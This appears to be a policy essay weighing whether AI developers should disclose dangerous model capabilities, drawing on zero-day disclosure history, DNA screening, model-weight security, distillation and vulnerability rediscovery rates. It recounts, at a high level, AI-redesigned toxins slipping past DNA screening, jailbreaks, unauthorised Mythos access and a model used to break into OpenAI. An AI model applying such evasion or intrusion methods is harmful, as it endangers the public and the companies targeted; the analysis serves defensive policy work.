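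Flaws are also useful for little besides breaking into computers, so patching them takes nothing useful from the computers' owners. Most dangerous AI capabilities, however, have good uses. Software that can redesign a toxin can also design medicines, and a model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the people who write patches. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from such abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as "a powerful driver of innovation", but their release gives people permanent access to abilities that some will misuse. Anyone removing a capability therefore has to decide how much good use to give up.

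The number of machines an attacker can enter normally falls month by month after a patch comes out, whereas the number of people who have an AI capability tends to rise over time because, as Toner argues, matching it keeps getting cheaper. Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as irreversible and notes that users can remove a model's safeguards fairly easily. Defences can improve in the meantime, so the danger need not grow as fast as the number of users.

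An agency that holds an exploit has tested it and knows what it does, but AI developers are often less sure what their models can do. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for hacking, and the ability appeared anyway. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) warns that a capability can remain undetected for some time and that other people may bring it out later by training the model further or connecting it to other software. A developer could therefore disclose everything it knows about a model and still omit its most dangerous capability.

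Capabilities also come in degrees. The OpenBSD flaw either crashed a machine or did not, but it is much harder to say how much a model must help a would-be poisoner before its developer should report it. Many of the 66 experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Asked on a form whether the danger is "high", one person might have 10 expected deaths in mind and another 1,000. Several experts also worried that a system built to catch sudden jumps would miss a series of small improvements that add up to an equally large one.

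AI companies' own rules for reporting flaws reflect some of these difficulties. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reports. Companies whose policies mentioned AI problems welcomed reports of flaws that engineers can fix, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's data. But of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, only 3 accepted reports of them. Google explained that preventing jailbreaks completely might be infeasible, and OpenAI excluded some issues because they "cannot be fixed directly".

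This supports the critics less than it seems to. Only two companies gave the lack of a fix as a reason for rejecting reports about AI. More companies objected that the model was behaving as expected, or that the supposed flaw had no demonstrable effect on security. A company that pays for valid reports also saves money by accepting fewer kinds of report.

### A finding that did have a patch

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, and many use software to check orders for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began a project with his colleague Bruce Wittmann to test this software. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they used AI tools to rewrite the sequences of a known toxin while trying to preserve its function. The screening software did not recognise the new versions.

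The team handled this discovery like a zero-day. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) reports that the team worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published its results in October 2025, after the fixes were in wide use. Anyone who wants the sensitive data and code must apply to a nonprofit, whose experts check their identity and reasons. The engineering news site GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The researchers worked only with computer predictions, so it is unclear whether the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

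The patch to DNA screening software is probably the best counterexample to the claim that AI capabilities have no patch. But the design tools, some of them open source, can still do what they did before. The fix was possible because anyone who orders DNA made from a design must go through a supplier, and the suppliers were willing to cooperate. Other misuses, such as using a model to write convincing lies, have no such checkpoint.

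Microsoft concedes that the comparison with a zero-day "isn't perfect", because the team was looking for weaknesses before anyone had exploited them. That is an odd reason, since researchers report most software flaws before anyone has used them in an attack. A better reason is the 3 percent that the updated software missed. A good patch completely removes a flaw from every machine that installs it, while a filter stops most attempts and the attacker can try again with a different design.

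### Defences that take years

DNA screening took a long time to build. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy with verification and penalties that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who spends federal money on life science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, but the policy does not cover laboratories without federal funding. The suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus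 experiment.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter asking for a law that requires screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in a defence that other companies operate, but leaders of DNA companies signed the letter too. Google DeepMind has developed a trial watermark for proteins that AI designs, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents as an aid to screening. The watermark would do little against someone who chose a design tool without it.

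*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A determined buyer could still look for a supplier that falls short, so it also wants published information to leave unclear which suppliers might let an order through. Project Zero does almost the opposite when it names the maker of a flawed product within about a week. Publicity puts pressure on a careless company in both cases, but naming a careless DNA supplier would also tell an attacker which supplier to try.

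Screening will not reach every country at the same speed. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) takes the argument that poorly funded organisations face stronger attackers but cannot absorb AI defences, and applies it to whole states. Hopkins is more hopeful about DNA screening in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). She thinks the conditions the US sets for selling in its market could lead foreign suppliers to screen their orders without an international treaty.

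Unlike a Windows patch, which repairs only one flaw, a slow defence such as a good screening system can stop a dangerous order whichever model helped to design it, including models that nobody has trained yet. But the work has to start years before the danger arrives. If that is right, the lack of a quick patch is a reason to tell defenders about dangerous capabilities earlier, as long as the warning does not reveal too much.

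### Announcing a capability without publishing the method

Shevlane and Dafoe are concerned with research that attackers could use. Kokotajlo and Toner mostly want developers to disclose what their models can do, which reveals much less. The objection therefore applies less to Kokotajlo and Toner's proposals than it would to a proposal to publish every model.

O'Brien and colleagues designed a reporting system to account for this difference, basing it loosely on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator, who would pass the serious reports to agencies and companies that could act before the public found out. They acknowledge that defenders need time, which they have only if hostile groups do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it.

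One of their invented cases, from June 2024, involves a biological design tool whose output can evade DNA screening, and others are likely to have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Government laboratories confirm the finding, officials ask the developer to limit who can use the tool, and DNA companies work on screening that does not depend on resemblance to known pathogens. In reality, Horvitz's team had by then been working confidentially for months on nearly the same weakness. So people were already discussing the general danger in public while the details that would have helped an attacker stayed private.

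An announcement can still do some harm, because a rival that learns a capability is possible knows that trying to match it could succeed. If the developer makes the announcement vaguer to avoid this, defenders may be unable to use it. A DNA supplier cannot do much with the news that a model is "good at biology", but it can act on a confidential report that certain kinds of redesigned toxin pass its checks.

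### Four examples

The comparison with software flaws works better for some AI secrets than for others. The table applies the same questions to four of them.

| Secret | Who can fix it? | How fast? | How completely? | What does disclosure give an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of software flaws found by a model | The maker of each program | Days to months, or longer for volunteers | Fully, on machines with the patch | A target, until owners install the patch |
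| A model skilled in dangerous biology | Its developer, with help from DNA suppliers and health agencies | Hours to restrict access, years to build other defences | Partly | Little from an announcement, the whole ability from the weights |
| An algorithmic secret | Nobody, since nothing is broken | No fix to wait for | Not at all | A cheaper or stronger model, if the attacker can afford to train one |
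| Copied weights | Nobody can recall the copy | Only slower defences remain | Not at all | Almost nothing from news of the theft |

The analogy is exact for the list of software flaws. The software's makers can repair them, and the finder should normally tell the makers before anybody else. AI can also help with the repairs. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 percent, according to the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The customs for disclosing flaws are under strain, but their basic logic still applies.

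With the biology model, the answers depend on who has the weights. A developer that keeps them on its own machines can cut off a suspicious user within hours. Once it publishes them, it cannot, so it has to make any repair before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly, though it describes protections for such models as immature overall. Coordinated disclosure is still a reasonable guide to whom the developer should tell and in what order, but not to what happens next. A DNA supplier that hears about the model can make misuse harder, but it cannot end the danger.

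An algorithmic secret has very little in common with a software flaw. Suppose a company discovers how to train a model at a tenth of the usual cost. The discovery doesn't expose a mistake in anyone's product, so there is no vendor to notify, and publishing the method would not give hospitals or other users a patch to install. A lone criminal without the computers and skill to train a model would gain little from it. Publication would mainly help other developers, both careful and careless. Defenders need to know that dangerous models may soon become cheaper, because that leaves them less time to prepare, but they can act on that warning without learning the method. Trade secrets or nuclear research would be a better comparison for this kind of secret.

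In the last example, a thief has already copied a model's weights. The developer is in a similar position to the NSA after the Shadow Brokers took its tools, because secrecy no longer keeps the model from the people most likely to misuse it. A warning would help everyone else and give the thief almost no new information. But the NSA could warn one company, which then released a patch. The developer would have to warn everyone the model might be used against, and most of them could only improve their general defences. The developer could still follow the software example closely by reporting every unpatched flaw the model had found, since the thief can now use the same model to look for them.

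## Whether secrets can be kept from thieves

People on every side of the debate agree that a secret is safer to keep if nobody can steal it, but they disagree about whether anyone can guard one that well. After WannaCry, Bossert said the government needed to better protect the flaws it kept. He assumed that it could, but Schneier doubted it. AI developers have the same problem with model weights, which are very expensive to produce, and with unpublished methods, which an employee could explain in a short conversation.

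### Hacking tools that got out

In 2017, the year the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, WikiLeaks published a collection of stolen CIA documents known as Vault 7. The documents revealed how the agency broke into Apple and Android phones in operations overseas, and how it had tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices. The source was Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer. Fortune (2024) reports that he received a 40-year prison sentence, most of it for what the government called the biggest theft of classified information in the agency's history. Matthew Olsen, an assistant attorney general, said in the Department of Justice announcement that Schulte had directly risked the lives of CIA personnel. The judge had no doubt that the damage was massive, but said "we will likely never know the full extent".

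Peter Williams sold his employer's secrets rather than giving them away as Schulte had. Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before becoming general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for governments. Uren (2025) recounts in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that Williams admitted selling eight exploit components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that claims to resell what it buys to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government. According to CyberScoop, prosecutors said the tools were meant only for the United States and its allies.

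*Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* reports that Williams received $1.3 million in cryptocurrency between 2022 and 2025 (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). He sold the tools for less than 4 percent of the $35 million that Trenchant estimated it had lost. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison. The US Treasury announced sanctions against the broker at the same time, as Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports. Six days later, ClearanceJobs (2026) still listed the identity of the stolen tools as an unanswered question. Outsiders will find it hard to connect the tools to later attacks without knowing which ones were stolen.

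The Williams case also shows that a government that buys an exploit depends on the seller's security as well as its own. An agency could guard its copy perfectly and still lose the secret through a manager at the company that made it.

Exploits can escape without an insider's help, because an agency that uses one has to send it to someone else's computer. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group of the same name, which researchers regard as Chinese. The group was using tools from the Equation Group, a hacking group linked to the NSA, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published any Windows tools. Buckeye's versions differed from the published ones, so they probably came from another source. The most likely explanation is that Buckeye observed the tools during an NSA attack and built its own versions, but CERT-EU (2019), the security team for the European Union's institutions,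 notes that nobody knows how the group obtained them.

In a second case, Check Point Research showed in 2021 that an exploit Microsoft had attributed to another Chinese group, APT31, was a replica of an American one made by the Equation Group. APT31 had the original exploit's files more than two years before the Shadow Brokers leak. It copied the exploit in 2014 and was using its version by 2015, including against American targets.

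If a skilled opponent can learn an exploit by watching it work, an agency risks losing the secret every time it uses the exploit. Leaving the exploit unused avoids this risk but produces no intelligence. This tradeoff may be one reason most of the secret flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied turned up on very few machines.

### Thefts that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often secrets escape, because the public hears only about failures. An agency that has guarded its exploits for twenty years has no reason to announce it, so the public record makes secrecy look harder than it is. But a thief who copies a tool and uses it carefully may never appear in the record either, which has the opposite effect. Nobody outside the agencies can say which effect is larger.

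Thefts can go undetected for years. Williams sold tools over about three years, and APT31 copied the American exploit seven years before Check Point published the evidence. So the lack of any known theft from an organisation in the past two or three years is only weak evidence that none has happened.

The known cases show that even very well-protected organisations can lose secrets. The NSA and the CIA vet their staff, keep their secrets in guarded buildings and can have leakers sent to prison for decades, yet both lost hacking tools. To keep its own secrets, an AI company that hires quickly and wants its researchers to talk freely to each other would have to do better than both agencies did against some of the same opponents.

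### Guarding model weights

Model weights are easier to guard than exploits in one respect, their size. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study based partly on interviews with 32 experts, points out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage. A thief who copies that much data is easier to notice than one who copies a short program. Also, most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a developer can let them use the weights without being able to read or copy them.

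An agency can lock away an exploit it isn't using, but a company that sells a model has to keep it running on machines connected to the internet. The weights are also exceptionally valuable to steal. A thief pays nothing for the training, and RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The stolen copy would run without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

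RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that is a priority target of a state's hackers. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, such attackers have expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". A developer at level 3 should therefore expect to stop a criminal gang but not an intelligence service determined to steal its weights.

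Each security level depends on what attackers can do, so a developer could fall to a lower level without weakening its defences. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources of their own. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Although getting into a company's systems is much easier than getting terabytes of weights out, criminals can also hire a team this small.

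### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that outside reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

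Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt whether the reviewers could tell level 3 from slightly less. But the more important question is whether the company could stop a state, and Anthropic had already answered that itself. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in a risk report published in August that its protection of models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 was inadequate. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other leading developer met that standard either. A company has little to gain by exaggerating its weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous accounts.

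States that use new chains of zero-days are also a growing threat, partly because of models like Anthropic's own. A foreign government with a model comparable to Mythos Preview could look for such chains in the software that AI companies use.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, so a company that adopted them alone would risk falling behind rivals that did not. This risk shows why the companies haven't simply fixed the problem, and it supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, that the government should require them to do more. Rosen also wants the government to share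 classified threat assessments with the companies. Nevo goes further and proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The Financial Times described weak defences but no theft. RAND counts at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. The lack of any confirmed theft since then is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency that had stolen weights could run them on its own machines, out of the developer's sight, and would have good reason to keep quiet.

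### Secrets that fit in a person's memory

Even if a developer guarded its weights perfectly, the knowledge of how to make them could still leak. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's five levels to algorithmic secrets. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways such a secret can get out. The experts rated the routes that depend on people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Some of these routes only require an attacker to listen, because a researcher may say too much at a conference or a party.

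How hard an algorithmic secret is to guard depends on how long it is, how many people need it for their work, where they have written it down, and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. A trick that takes three sentences to explain is easier to steal than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, because anyone can remember it. Short secrets are not always less important. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, can be described briefly enough that an eavesdropper could have learned it from a phone call.

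Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method provides no model but can be used in every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made language models much more useful. A rival that had stolen this idea before its publication could have improved each new generation of its own models. But a thief without enough computers, data and engineers could do little with the idea except sell it. A criminal gang would therefore probably prefer the weights, while a state with strong AI companies might prefer the methods.

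The methods can be very valuable to a thief. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stole sixteen months of a rival's progress could match the rival's performance with about a quarter of the computing it would otherwise have needed. Stolen methods would help a country most if it had trouble buying advanced chips.

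To protect its methods, a developer mainly has to divide up knowledge so that few people know the whole of any important secret. Levels 1 and 2 require little more than ordinary good practice, and level 3 adds formal classification of secrets and a programme for spotting disloyal insiders. At levels 4 and 5, researchers might have to work in isolated buildings, pass government-style vetting and accept limits on travel, remote work and whom they talk to. Some of these measures would take years to prepare and might need government help. They would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers carry their knowledge with them, while weights can stay in one place.

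Dividing up knowledge also worsens the problem that Kokotajlo sees in secret projects, where too few people check whether a system is safe. Only the few people who see the whole design can notice a problem with it as a whole. Better security against spies could therefore make a dangerous mistake inside the company more likely.

Events in December 2026 showed how damaging the theft of an unpublished discovery could be. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA warned that recent, undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. According to Mehta, officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Eight technology companies, including these two, urged organisations to move to newer encryption as soon as possible.

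The newer encryption is a kind of patch, but it can't protect data somebody has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they have the means. A spy who stole the companies' discoveries next year could read messages sent this year. If the discoveries are mainly mathematical, they might also be short enough for one person to remember.

### Using a model without taking it

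An intruder who gains access to a running model gets much less than someone who copies the weights. The model stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can record what the intruder asks and can cut off access once it notices the intrusion.

The accidental leak of March 2026 revealed that Mythos existed but did not give anyone access to it. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, also leaked around the same time, according to *AI #162*, a weekly review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

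A more serious failure followed in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) said they had used the model regularly in the two weeks since, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside suppliers' systems. Two days after Bloomberg's story, Fortune (2026) wrote that the group reportedly still had access. David Lindner, a security expert, told the magazine he was not surprised the model had leaked so quickly.

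Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and on one anonymous source. Anthropic's statement neither confirmed nor denied the story. The claim that the group launched no attacks is harder to check than the claim that it had access, so it deserves more caution.

If the report is right, a group that Anthropic had not approved was using the model from the first day, which is awkward for supporters of restricted release. The group apparently meant no harm, but the next one might. Every partner and supplier with access to a model gives intruders another target, so the risk grew as Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. Restriction still did some good, because a few people who have to avoid attention can search far less code than thousands of attackers who can use a model openly.

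Anthropic's later figures on misuse are also mildly encouraging. Its September 2026 threat report describes cyber misuse that the company detected between December 2025 and August 2026. All of those cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which anyone can buy. But Anthropic published only some of the cases it detected, and it may have missed others.

### Copying a model through its answers

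Distillation trains a new model on a rival model's answers to a very large number of questions, so it requires no break-in. The copy is usually incomplete because the new model learns only what the answers reveal. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes an advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI treat distillation as an attack on the model. Distillation resembles what Buckeye probably did to the NSA, because in both cases an opponent learned from watching the other side's technology work.

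In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In a threat report published the same week, Anthropic accused laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

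The joint advisory makes the accusations more credible than they would be from the companies alone. But the American developers would benefit from limits on cheap Chinese competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the account records that would show who asked what. It is also hard to tell how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success with far less computing at least partly to its new methods, though a laboratory that innovates can also copy its rivals.

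Developers can limit distillation by closing accounts that ask suspicious patterns of questions. They have more trouble stopping a company that buys records of other people's conversations with a model, a problem that Martindale (2026) calls elusive in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The customers in those conversations may be genuine, so the developer has no suspicious account to close. Governments could punish the companies that benefit, but China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

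A developer can rule out distillation only if no outsider uses the model. As distillation becomes more effective, the public may therefore have to wait longer to find out what the leading models can do.

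## How soon others find the same thing

Even if an agency guards a flaw perfectly, somebody else may find it independently. The agency's silence then leaves its own citizens open to attack by the second finder, whom the agency may not know about. Secrecy has little benefit if others usually find a flaw within months, but if they hardly ever do, the officials who defend it have a much better case than EternalBlue suggests.

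In 2017 two teams published measurements of how often this happens, and their answers seemed far apart.

### Two attempts to count

Ablon and Bogart studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, shared with them by a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. Outsiders almost never see such data, and the two researchers thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold. They tried to find out whether anyone had since made each flaw public, either in a security patch or in a blog post by someone who hadn't realised it was a security problem. Over the 14 years, others had found and published about 40 percent. But a holder who checks the stockpile once a year and throws out whatever has become public would lose a median of only 5.76 percent each time, or less than 1 percent if they checked every 90 days.

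The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter were public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of program reliably predicted how long an exploit would last, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because a seller can offer the same flaw to several customers.

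*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records of reported flaws to measure how often different people find the same one. If two people independently report the same flaw before the patch comes out, the maker may mark the second report as a duplicate or credit both finders. The study covered serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained Heartbleed. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7 percent) had at least two independent finders. The share was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. One flaw had 11 duplicate reports.

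These figures replaced higher ones. According to the security news site Naked Security, the first version of the study covered more than 4,300 flaws and found that others rediscovered 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. Herr and colleagues then realised that some of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports from one person or from Google's own testing software. They checked Chrome's duplicates by hand and published the lower figures three months after the first version.

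Herr and colleagues also withdrew a more alarming estimate from the first version of their paper. They had suggested that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government was keeping secret and others had rediscovered. They based this on their rediscovery rates and a guess at the size of the NSA's stockpile, but left it out of the revised version because nobody outside the government knows how the flaws in the stockpile differ from ordinary ones.

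### Why the answers differ

The developers at BUSBY had picked flaws that made good weapons, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to get them fixed. The flaws that make good weapons are probably harder to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicate reports for 16.9 percent of its most serious flaws, compared with 28.1 percent of flaws one level less serious.

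The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found only when it became public, so their data would miss a foreign intelligence service that discovered one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry most about this kind of discovery. Ablon and Bogart accept that the overlap between two secret stockpiles could be higher than their figure, since both sides may search in similar ways. It could also be lower, because an agency that already has a few ways into a target has little reason to look for more.

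The software makers' records also have gaps. Hardly anyone reports a flaw after the patch is out, and criminals don't report flaws at all. The records can also leave out honest finders. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had been in OpenSSL for years. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the study does not count this well-known case as a rediscovery.

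But the disagreement is smaller than the headline figures suggest. RAND's 5.76 percent is the median of the yearly losses, so a few years in which many flaws became public hardly affect it. In a separate analysis of the 127 exploits with usable dates, Ablon and Bogart found that half were public after 5.07 years. If others had found a steady 5.76 percent a year, about three quarters would still have been secret by then. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant risk of discovery to calculate the average life of 6.9 years, which implies that about 13.5 percent become public each year, close to the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since the two teams measured different things, but anyone who cites RAND's median to show that rediscovery is rare is relying on the RAND result more favorable to that claim.

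Nobody has measured the overlap between two governments' stockpiles, because neither would show its list to the other. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way around this. Each state would describe its flaws in a standard form that gives the product, the type of mistake and the faulty function. A cryptographic calculation would then reveal only the flaws that appear on more than one list. A state would have good reason to disclose those, since its rival can use them too. The weak point is that two states could describe the same flaw differently and miss the match.

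### Five years of secrecy

If others find a fixed share *r* of the remaining secret flaws each year, then after *n* years they have found 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ of the original flaws. At 5.7 percent a year, 94.3 percent of the flaws are still secret after one year and about 75 percent after five, so others have found about 25 percent by then.

| Share found each year | Basis | Share found after five years |
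|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's median year | 25% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 49% |
| 13.5% | Implied by RAND's average life of 6.9 years | 52% |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, first version, low end | 56% |
| 20% | Herr and colleagues, first version, high end | 67% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android only | 71% |

The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years. Most of these figures imply a chance of roughly 50% or less that nobody else would find the underlying flaw in that time.

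All of this assumes a constant rate, but the evidence suggests that the rate changes. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. For Android, others had found 13.9 percent of the flaws after one month, 20.2 percent after three and 21.9 percent after a year. If this levelling-off is real, a flaw that survives its first few months is probably hard to find, and the share found after five years may be only a little higher than after one. But the records effectively stop when the patch appears, so the curve would flatten even if people kept finding the same flaws. RAND's data have no such cut-off, and they also show many early discoveries, but the losses continue for years.

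The more flaws an agency keeps, the more likely it is that others will find at least one of them. Suppose it keeps 20, and others have a 5.7 percent chance of finding each one within a year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that they find at least one is 69 percent. If the chance for each flaw is 12.7 percent, the chance of finding at least one rises to 93 percent. An official who reviews one flaw at a time sees a small risk each time and may never calculate the combined risk.

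The harm then depends on who the second finder is. If a researcher finds the flaw and reports it, the flaw gets patched and the agency loses its exploit. If an attacker finds it, defenders may first learn of it from an attack. A study that Mosk cites found that such flaws stay unpatched for a median of 9 days, and an average of 34, after somebody detects the attack.

### Sparse or dense flaws

Dan Geer, a security expert at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, spoke in August 2014 about whether software flaws are sparse or dense, a question he credited to Schneier. Geer (2014) argues in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* that removing one of six flaws is a real improvement, while removing one of six thousand has "no detectable value".

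Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all. Under his plan, it would offer ten times any competing bid and publish everything it bought, which would make every other country's stockpile useless even if the US didn't know what was in it. Some sellers would refuse to deal with Americans. But they would know that searches were becoming automated, so someone else might soon find the same flaw and sell it to Washington, leaving them with nothing. The plan fails if flaws are plentiful, because the government would have to keep buying them indefinitely.

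How often separate teams find the same flaws can be used to estimate how many flaws a program has. According to *Cybersecurity after Mythos* (2026), Geer asked whether flaws could be counted like frogs in a pond. If biologists mark and release 100 frogs, then later catch 100 and find that 10 are marked, the pond holds about 1,000. Likewise, if two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 10 are the same, the program has about 1,000. This estimate is probably too low, because some flaws are easier to find and both teams will tend to find those.

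If flaws are sparse, two searchers will often find the same one, so the flaws most worth repairing are also the riskiest to keep secret. Secrets last longer when flaws are dense, but repairs achieve less. The two main arguments for disclosure, the risk of rediscovery and the value of repair, are therefore either both strong or both weak. Ablon and Bogart raise an exception, a program with few flaws that are all very hard to find. Others would seldom find a flaw that an agency kept secret, so keeping it would be fairly safe, but patching it would remove one of the few ways in.

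*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the chance of rediscovery to estimate how hard it was to find flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. It concluded that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others. Browser makers search their own code unusually thoroughly, though, and a neglected program may have so many flaws that one patch makes little difference.

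Geer also warned that machines had begun to write huge web applications that contained flaws, and that he could not predict how this might change his analysis. If AI introduces new flaws as fast as it finds old ones, the supply of flaws could last indefinitely.

### What AI search changes

The people in both studies could read only a small part of the world's software. Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues that this is why attackers have done so well. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 10 independently. On average, only one flaw will be found by both, so attackers still have nine after defenders fix the ones they found.

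If a model lets the defenders find 75 of the 100 flaws, attackers who still find 10 on their own are left with two or three that the defenders missed. If the attackers have an equally good model and also find 75, the number they have left depends on how much the two searches overlap. With independent searches, they are left with about 19. If both sides use the same model and it finds the same 75 each time, they are left with none, provided the defenders patch everything first. Chauvin expects two searches of the same code with the same model to overlap heavily, which helps defenders who search and patch early.

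An agency that finds flaws with a widely available model should expect others to have them already, which is bad for anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret. Attackers faced a similar overlap with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program random data until it crashes, and avoided it by looking in the parts of programs that nobody had fuzzed. An agency could try the same approach, but a model can read nearly any source code, so it leaves fewer parts unexamined.

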